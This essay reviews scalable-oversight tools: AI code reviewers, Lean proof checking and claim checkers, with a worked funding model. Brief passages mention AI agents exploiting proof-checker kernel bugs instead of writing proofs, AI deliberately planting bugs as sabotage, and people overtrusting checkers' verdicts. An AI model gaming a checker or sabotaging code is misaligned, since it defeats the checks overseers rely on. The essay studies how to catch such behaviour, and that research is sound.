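| Cynthia and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, on public projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% |
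| Zhong and colleagues | People | The project adopted the suggested code | 56.5% |

A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, or fix the problem and forget to mark it. When Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied, they found that the developer had accepted the advice in 114. In 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the AI's suggestion was wrong. Copilot's higher resolution rate doesn't mean it is the better reviewer. Many of its resolved comments were about documentation and style, while 89% of Codex's were about defects in how the program worked.

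The data behind the large gap between people and AI in the last two rows predate the strongest 2026 models. The gap may also reflect the kinds of comment each makes. More than 95% of AI comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. People also asked what the code was for, discussed tests and explained things to each other, which could lead to suggestions that fit the project better.

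These studies tracked what happened to comments but didn't measure whether reviewers reached better verdicts. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who read AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and neither saved time nor became more confident. The AI reviews had redirected their attention. Stronger AI reviewers might produce a better result, but higher scores for the AI working alone can't establish that.

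Outcomes for whole changes are even harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted 45.2% of changes with comments only from AI reviewers, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. Maintainers may have left the less promising changes to the AI, and good review should lead to bad changes being rejected.

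Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. They report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but they give no figures or comparison group. Some code already gets little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of AI-written changes to popular projects had no recorded review, and that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on such changes. The true share without human review could be lower than 61%, because some maintainers may read code without leaving a comment. It could also be higher, because the 61% excludes changes that only AI agents reviewed.

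### What does not carry over from code

A code reviewer's success may depend largely on tests that a computer can run. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models accept or reject program fixes by GPT-5.4. Of 154 fixes, 101 were defective, most often because something was missing. In one, GPT-5.4 had to make a program reject any value other than true or false. Its check looked correct, but the program still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to "true".

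Guo and colleagues first gave the reviewers an organised summary of the changes and possible omissions in 32 fixes, without testing any of it. GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective fixes but also rejected 86% of the good ones. The researchers then supplied the official test results for another 122 fixes, and two of the six reviewers, including GPT-4.1, classified every fix correctly.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this perfect score is an upper bound, because the tests used in the review also determined which fixes counted as correct. When they replaced the official test results with automatic error checks and AI-written tests, their review system caught 76% of defective fixes but also rejected 66% of good ones. So even in code, a weak reviewer needs a source of good tests.

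A test can also correct a mistake that many reviewers share. *Refute-or-Promote* describes how more than 80 AI agents all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some were assigned to argue against the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. A general protocol that relied on argument alone would have approved the false report. There is no comparable test for whether a summary fairly represents a drug trial.

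Even in software, tests can't fully determine whether work is good. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment by METR, an independent AI evaluator, in which maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests and would have rejected many of them. Formal verification can rule out more errors than tests can, but only errors that somebody has specified. Judging whether code suits a project is more like judging an essay or a research plan than finding bugs, so a code reviewer's record on bugs is a poor guide to how well it would make such judgments.

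Code reviewers also benefit from having the relevant material in one place, since a repository usually contains the rest of the program, its tests and its history. A reviewer of a drug summary might need the trial report, the original trial plan, unpublished patient data and other trials of the same drug. Some of these could be missing or confidential, and the results from private repositories suggest that reviewers perform worse when context is harder to find.

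Quick feedback would be the hardest advantage to reproduce outside code. Engineers usually understand the code changes they write, can investigate a comment the same day and have a reason to fix a real bug. OpenAI can record how they respond and use that to improve the reviewer. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired to grade comments had difficulty with code they hadn't written. A doctor reading an AI-written summary of a trial they didn't run is in a similar position, and might never find out if the summary is misleading.

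OpenAI's method for training CriticGPT may transfer to other fields better than the critic itself. A doctor could take an accurate trial summary, delete the sentence about patients who dropped out and record what was missing. Other doctors could then rate critiques of the summary, knowing what was deleted. McAleese and colleagues chose to plant errors because they wanted a method for open-ended tasks that have no automatic score. But a medical version would need a lot of doctors' time, and its critic might overlook any kind of error the doctors hadn't thought to plant.

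## What do proof checkers settle, and what do they leave to people?

A proof checker settles whether a proof establishes the exact statement its author wrote down. People still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant and whether it was worth proving. A domain-specific tool has advanced furthest in mathematics, because the checker's result doesn't depend on whether any reader can follow the proof.

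### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof checker most mathematicians use. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and then writes a proof. Lean's website gives this example:

```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
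```

The top line is the claim that *n* factorial is greater than zero for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. The line below it is the proof, by induction on *n*. This leaves two cases: 0! is positive, and if *n*! is positive then so is (*n* + 1)!. A search procedure called "grind" proves both from the definition of factorial, in which 0! is 1 and (*n* + 1)! is (*n* + 1) × *n*!.

Nobody has to trust the search procedure, because it must turn each proof into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. One rule is that a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A together give a proof of B. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a professor or a deceptive AI model.

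People have to trust the kernel, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in it. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had seen an agent do this only when somebody told it to.

Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug. In October they added one called con-leche, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but the compiler that turns the kernel into a working program could still contain bugs. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written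 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

### Three formalisations in 2026

For most of Lean's history, the main obstacle to using it was the labour of formalising proofs. Proofs written for people skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work, but a Lean proof needs every step and can build only on what somebody has already formalised. In 2026, AI agents began doing most of this work.

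Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap in his earlier version. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a project to formalise a proof. Its goal is to reduce the theorem, by 2029, to results known by the late 1980s.

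Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced a complete formal proof in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main community mathematics library. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. The companion report, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, says that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the theorem.

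Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that keeps a map of which statements depend on which.

Before working on a statement, the agents usually had others check whether it was true, and this caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer argued a case instead of computing it and approved a false statement, but another agent found a counterexample. The agents were using a form of critique to choose what to attempt. The kernel still checked their proofs, so a bad critique could waste their time but couldn't get a false theorem into the finished proof.

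The AI company Axiom Math formalised the much longer proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), published on 26 October, describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

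The work exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were small, such as typos or missing conditions, but the agents found more serious discrepancies in 34 places. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, calls a key part of the classification. The theorem was true, but its published proof was wrong despite having passed peer review, so Axiom proved it another way.

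Mathematicians already believed the theorem in both of these cases, but OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October with a Lean version, was new. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) roughly describes the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation would do.

The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs OpenAI had released. He quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Scalable oversight is meant for situations very close to this one. The Lean version gave experts a reason to believe the proof before they could follow it.

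Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports that only about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release came with any Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### Does the statement say what people meant?

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the faulty version as a well-formed statement.

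That mistake would be found as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement, because it is false. A true statement that is weaker than people think is more dangerous, since Lean will accept a proof of it. For example, one paper in OpenAI's release claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena counts about 38 results like this among the 290 that came with Lean code. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume it does.

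How much a person must read to trust a statement depends little on the length of its proof. The table compares the two formalised proofs with the Hodge conjecture, a geometry problem that has been stated in Lean.

| Theorem | Lean code for the proof | What a person must check to trust the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | One line, using Mathlib's definitions |
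| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | None (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic also used a separate tool to confirm that the agents had proved the statement in a short reference file that used only Mathlib. Mathlib lacks most of the definitions needed to state the classification, so that statement relies on an AI-written library and is harder to check. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit none of the infinite families.

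Xena argues that the strongest evidence that the statement is correctly formalized is that Axiom proved it. A proof does rule out some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could pass the checker. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove, because a list that admits more groups is more likely to cover everything. Somebody may have to read the definitions to find that kind of mistake.

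A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and finds that the Lean version doesn't match the written argument. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case.

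The theorem in the Lean file is still true despite the mismatch, since a valid proof is enough whichever argument it uses. But the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its steps. The general result concerns the hardest possible texts, so it doesn't show how often AI will mistranslate a typical paper.

### Does the result matter?

Lean accepts a correct proof of a trivial theorem in the same way as a correct proof of a famous one. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

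The proof may also be hard to build on. The companion report includes Claude's own assessment that the proof isn't readable as mathematics. Several of its theorems are named after famous results but cover only the special cases this proof needed. Updating Lean and Mathlib once changed about a quarter of the proof files. Even checking the proof takes unusual resources. Xena reports that compiling it exhausted the available memory and required temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

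In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising far more of mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Deciding which definitions to use and how general to make a theorem takes judgment about what later mathematicians will need, which a proof checker's kernel can't supply.

### Verified software

Programmers can use the same tools to prove that software meets its specification. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that people have verified cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems this way, but that even experts find the proofs slow to write.

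The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Langley (2026) reports in *We have proof automation now* that seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. Langley expects AI to remove much of this work. Once the specification is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, so a programmer can leave the proof to a model.

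The main job left to people is therefore the specification. A commenter on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that formal verification can't show whether programmers wrote down the right thing.

Suppose a company wants to prove that its payment software never charges a customer twice. It might specify that each order leads to at most one successful charge. A program that never charges anyone would pass, so the company adds that every accepted order must lead to a charge. But no program can guarantee this if the bank's system is down, so the company has to decide what the software should do when the bank doesn't reply. And if a customer accidentally presses the "buy" button twice, the software may create two orders and charge for both without violating the specification. Somebody who understands the business has to notice each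 of these problems.

Most companies would probably prove only a few important properties. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application written in Lean that passes the official test suites for a standard example app. The developer proved only a few things about the application and describes most of the work as plain engineering. A company could do the same with payment software, proving the properties whose failure would cost the most and leaving the rest to tests and code reviewers.

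### Is mathematics an exception?

Many kinds of work have no formal statement to prove. If a summary says that a drug halved relapses, software can check that the relapse rate fell from, say, 24% to 12%. It can't prove that the summary is fair, because doctors have no formal definition of fairness. A hospital could require every summary to give the drop-out rate and check this automatically, but a summary could follow the rule and still mislead.

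Mathematics is unusual in having both an agreed standard of proof and a large library of definitions that experts have checked, so Lean's success is weak evidence that a code reviewer or claim checker would do as well with the same investment. Most such tools rely on language models, whose mistakes a more capable model might learn to exploit. Lean's kernel is also less specialised than it looks, since it checks proofs in number theory, group theory and computer science.

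The 2026 results support building tools in which a small, trusted program makes the final decision and AI does the rest. Such tools can become more useful as general models improve. Lean was already 13 years old when Anthropic used agents running on a general-purpose model to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers.

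Proof checkers and general protocols also complement each other. Debate has trouble with arguments that one wrong step can ruin, but Lean handles those well. Lean can't check whether 5,600 lines of definitions mean what group theorists think they mean, but a critic or a debater could point to a suspicious line and explain the problem to an expert. Researchers could test this by planting mistakes in Mathlib's definitions, as OpenAI did with code to train CriticGPT, and comparing how many of them mathematicians find with and without a critic's help.

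## Do claim checkers help people judge factual answers?

Claim checkers can help people judge factual answers, but how much depends on what the checker shows them. In the most detailed study, quotations from web pages made people more accurate, while the checker's reasoning and verdict led them to accept its mistakes. Even the quotations stopped helping once people had more practice. A claim checker compares a text with sources that may be wrong or missing, usually using a fallible language model, so it can't settle a question the way Lean's kernel can settle whether a proof is valid.

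### The usual steps

A typical claim checker works in five steps:

1. Split the text into single factual claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search for relevant sources.
4. Decide whether the sources support the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole text.

Suppose an AI system writes this summary: "The trial tested Drug A on 600 adults over 60. It halved relapses. Only 2% of those who finished the trial had serious side effects. European regulators have approved it."

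| Claim after rewriting | What the sources show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial tested Drug A on 600 adults over 60 | The trial report gives the same number and age group | Supported |
| Drug A halved relapses among adults over 60 in the trial | Relapses fell from 24% to 12% | Supported |
| 2% of patients who finished the Drug A trial had serious side effects | The report gives 2%, but a third of patients dropped out, mostly because of side effects | Supported |
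| European regulators have approved Drug A | The regulator's website lists the drug as under review | Contradicted |

Three of the four claims pass, so the summary scores 75%. Some stricter checkers reject a passage if any claim in it fails. The third claim passes under either rule, although it is the one most likely to mislead a doctor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, treats this as a limit of the approach, because readers can infer more from a sound claim than the evidence supports.

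The rewriting step can also change a claim's meaning. If the checker drops "over 60" from the second claim, it will test a broader claim than the one in the summary, and the verdict could change if the drug does nothing for younger adults. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) suggests treating missing context as important only if adding it would change the verdict.

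Extracted claims fairly often lose context. Annotators for *VeriFact* (2025) found that about 13% of the claims one well-known checker extracted were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. Two doctors who reviewed extracted facts for *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) rated about 95% of them complete. But one of the incomplete facts mentioned a risk of lymphoma without the hazard ratio, which a doctor would need to judge the size of the risk.

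### SAFE and its successors

The checker in the *VeriFact* test was SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. It uses a language model to rewrite each claim, check its relevance, search Google and decide whether the results support the claim. According to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

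If that sample was typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all claims, and SAFE was wrong on about 7%. These figures leave out any mistakes that SAFE and the annotators shared. The annotators were crowd workers, so the comparison doesn't show that SAFE could beat a professional fact-checker. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who compared the "superhuman" label to calling 1985 chess software superhuman.

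Later systems were mostly designed to perform the same steps more efficiently or selectively. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes three of them. VeriScore checks only verifiable claims, VeriFastScore uses a small trained model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact skips some searches when its confidence is already high.

A checker's score also depends heavily on its sources. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims from AI-written biographies against Wikipedia instead of the whole web. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. For methods that produced long answers, the switch lowered scores by about 20 points and changed their ranking.

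*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of annotators who had degrees in five fields. VeriScore and the annotators agreed on 69% of verdicts, a score of 0.27 when 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even these figures may make VeriScore look more reliable than it is, because the annotators relied mainly on the search results it had found. In the arts and humanities, the two annotators agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance.

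### Checking research reports

AI systems now write long research reports, which are much harder to check than biographies. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check claims in reports on questions in their own specialties, such as control theory and public health. The researchers hid among these claims 143 that they already knew to be true or false, including 120 with planted errors.

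The students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the students must have missed many of the planted errors. They then saw a checker's verdicts and reasons, and could revise their own verdicts. After one round they judged 80.4% of the claims correctly, compared with about 73% for that checker alone. They adopted 32 correct verdicts, rejected 19 wrong ones and were misled by four. Two more rounds with better checkers raised their accuracy to 90.9%. No group of students rechecked its work without a checker, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

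Huang and colleagues also compared checkers on 621 claims, including the hidden ones. All the checkers in the table except the last ran on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Share of supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
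| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | Not given |

SAFE and VeriScore search for a short passage that supports the claim, and often reject the claim if they can't find one. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake by accepting sources that are only loosely related. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, uses the whole report as context and generates follow-up questions about each source. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking 300 separately would cost about $350.

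The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because the students settled the benchmark's answers after reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. On outside datasets, it matched the existing labels on 84.6% of scientific claims and 82.0% of claims from general AI answers. Huang and colleagues raised their estimates to about 95% and 93% after finding faults in the labels. But they reviewed only claims where the checker and the label disagreed, so they could not find cases where both were wrong.

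### Google DeepMind's test of different kinds of help

An accurate claim checker may not help the person using it. Jain and colleagues tested whether checkers help, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct. The other raters were recruited online and had no special skill in checking facts.

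The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split each sentence into claims, search the web, select exact quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable runs, the confidence was about 61%.

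The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. The researchers then accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. On those sentences people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%, so the combination reached 89.3% overall. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

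Next they asked whether the checker could help people judge the hard sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. Ten separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output or none of it. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in five of these groups.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
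| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict did very well when the checker was right, but were much more likely than unaided raters to accept its mistakes. Adding its confidence score didn't solve the problem. Showing the verdict and confidence without the reasoning also made raters significantly worse at judging answers when the checker was wrong.

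Raters overtrusted the checker even though the interface warned them that the information could be misleading. In a further test, a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy did not reduce this overtrust. Only the quotations helped raters when the checker was right without hurting them when it was wrong. The opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, may have failed because raters had twice as much text to read and ignored it.

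The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Combined with the checker's confident verdicts, their majority votes raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But many of these raters could have taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A later round gives a fairer comparison because people with and without help worked over the same period. By then, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combined accuracy was about the same without help (90.3%) as with the quotations (90.5%). Showing people the full output, including confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. I think the division of work is the firmer result, since it improved on the checker alone in both rounds.

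### Two broader follow-ups

Rishub Jain, who co-led that study, also worked on two studies that covered more kinds of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception. Dividing the questions between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. On factual questions that required a web search, the AI scored 86.7% and people's majority vote scored 69.4%.

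In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more room for improvement. Claude Sonnet scored 65.3% and unaided groups of three people scored 62.5%, but choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers found no reliable way to choose between the two. Across 260 combinations of method and data, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

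One form of help in that study showed people up to three possible answers, each with a short justification. On factual questions, it lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The model that produced the answers had no web search, so people received plausible suggestions without sources. This is nearly the opposite of the help that worked in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues name evidence without a verdict as a promising next step. They also warn that the help may not explain all the differences between their groups.

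Members of the Google DeepMind team have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that continues this work with an initial $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

### Medicine, law and other fields

Claim checking is easiest to move to a new field when the right source is already available. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) tested a checker on medical messages that an AI model had edited to sound more empathetic. The checker compared each edited message with the original, which is much easier than checking it against the whole medical literature would be. Two urologists found possible fabrications or inaccuracies in 32 messages, and the checker flagged a related fact in 29 of them.

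Numerical claims in finance have a similar advantage. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares claims with data from company filings and uses logic software to check the arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. But like a proof checker, it can't check whether someone chose the numbers fairly.

A scientific source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. *DeepFact* counts a claim as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts it, so somebody has to judge credibility. It is also hard to tell from verdicts alone whether a checker understands the evidence. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Qwen3-32B gave the most correct verdicts on claims that misrepresented scientific studies, but GPT-5's reasoning was closer to experts' reasoning. All 84 claims were false, so a model that tended to call everything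 false would have scored well on verdicts.

Lawyers would face the same problem with conflicting sources. An AI system might describe a ruling accurately without mentioning that a higher court later overturned it. Many rulings and medical papers are also behind paywalls, and a checker that can't open the decisive source may wrongly reject a true claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, avoids this by separating "insufficient material" from "contradicted", but the user still has to find the source. A hospital or law firm that wanted a useful checker might have to pay for access to specialist databases as well as the software.

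New findings are even harder to check, because there may be no source to retrieve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checker works like a literature reviewer and can't run an experiment to test a claim. It would probably treat both a real discovery and a well-written fabrication as claims without enough support.

These tests mostly leave out forecasts and advice. *DeepFact* told students to avoid questions that asked for predictions or opinions. A checker could test the facts behind a sales forecast, such as last year's revenue, but not the forecast itself. Jain and colleagues counted a recommendation as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. A checker that followed this rule would tend to reject good advice that few people had heard of.

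### Showing help to raters

A checker for web facts won't be much use for judging a research plan, but the way it presents help to people might still be useful there. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher described fact-checking as a case study for methods the team hoped would generalise. The findings about overtrust have a fair chance of generalising because they concern how people respond to advice.

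Designers could start by making the evidence easier to read than the verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants found the evidence most useful whether the AI was right or wrong, but consulted it less often when they also saw an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of these participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. When earlier research offered links to outside pages, people clicked any of them only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed, but putting the passage on the same screen probably helps. For a code reviewer, the equivalent would be a failing test that the programmer can run.

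But access to evidence isn't enough by itself. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Guidance from the AI on how to do the research gave no overall advantage.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's verdict may also help. The PhD students in *DeepFact* decided first, and they rarely gave up a correct answer because the checker disagreed. But they were judging their own specialties, so deciding first may not be the reason. Shi and colleagues suggest testing the effect of deciding first directly. Programmers could likewise read a change before they open the AI's review, which might make them less likely to trust a review that finds no problems.

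With any tool, researchers need to measure how accurate people are when the AI is wrong, because overall accuracy can hide that people have become much worse at catching its mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, showing several possible answers barely changed people's overall accuracy, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

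## How should a lab or funder divide its money between the two?

A funder should mostly consider what its grant would add to what others will pay for anyway. A charity therefore has a better case for funding general protocols than for funding another code reviewer, because software companies already pay for code review. A lab can reasonably fund the reviewer instead, since nobody else will train one alongside its models. Both conclusions depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, and a simple model shows which ones matter most.

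### A worked model

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose half of the AI work that people struggle to check is code, a fifth is factual research, a tenth is mathematics, and a fifth is strategy, such as deciding which safety problems a lab should work on first. A funder can make one of two grants of the same size. The first would develop a protocol that makes judges slightly more accurate in every field. The second would improve a code reviewer, which would help a lot with code but with nothing else.

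| Field | Share of hard-to-check work | Accuracy points from the protocol | Accuracy points from the code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Factual research | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Strategy | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 4.6 | 7.5 |

The code tool does better on these figures. But if companies would deliver 12 of its 15 points without the grant, the grant adds only 3 points in code, or 1.5 overall. The protocol might also add nothing in code, perhaps because a commercial reviewer already gives the judge all the information a debater would.

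| Assumption | Protocol | Code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else pays for either | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Companies supply 12 of the tool's 15 points | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| The same, and the protocol adds nothing in code | 1.6 | 1.5 |

How much companies supply is the assumption that can reverse the ranking. The protocol ranks above the tool if companies supply more than 5.8 of the 15 points, or more than 11.8 if the protocol adds nothing in code.

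The mix of work has to change a lot to have the same effect. If there is no commercial supply, the code tool stays ahead as long as code makes up more than about 26% of hard-to-check work.

The totals also weight a point of accuracy equally in every field. If a point in strategy were worth more than about eight points elsewhere, the protocol would have the higher total even without any commercial supply. But its 2 points in strategy are the least certain figure in the table, because the debate experiments so far haven't tested anything like strategy.

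### Who else would pay?

Companies that use coding agents have a strong reason to buy code review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that if people must approve everything an agent writes, the review queue grows until it limits how fast the company can release software. Reviewers under time pressure then approve code because it looks right and passes its tests. The paper concludes that agents should take over review entirely. A company that agreed would buy more AI reviewers but have less use for tools that help people review code.

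Companies may still neglect the part of code review that matters most for safety. A programmer notices a false alarm immediately but may never learn about a missed bug, so a reviewer that flags too little can still sell well. A bug that an AI planted deliberately is especially likely to go unnoticed. The 3 points left for a charity in the model could therefore be worth more than the 12 that companies supply. A charity could get them without building a reviewer, by paying for a public test with planted sabotage and running every commercial reviewer through it.

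Labs have commercial reasons to pay for general protocols too. Kenton and colleagues expect that training with AI judges could become the main way to improve models on tasks without answer keys. Their examples include open-ended research and summarising long documents. Customers will pay for this work, and Google DeepMind already funds debate experiments. In the model, the charity should go back to funding the code tool if labs would supply more than 3.1 of the protocol's 4.6 points.

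A charity should look for work that labs have little reason to do or publish, such as studies with human judges, attempts to break a protocol, and mathematical theory. Claim checkers for fields with few paying customers may also qualify. A charity shouldn't fund debate just because its rules are general.

A lab that sells a coding agent faces a different choice. If it doesn't train a reviewer for its own models, it may have to rely on one that wasn't trained on its internal code or its engineers' responses. Most of the 15 points then depend on the lab's own decision, and customers help cover the cost. So a lab and a charity could agree on every number in the first table and still be right to spend their money differently.

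### Reach, size of effect and reviewers' time

Kenton and colleagues point out that an AI judge lets a developer train models on new kinds of task without engineering a reward for each one. Domain-specific tools require that engineering for each new kind of task, though it can be worth the effort.

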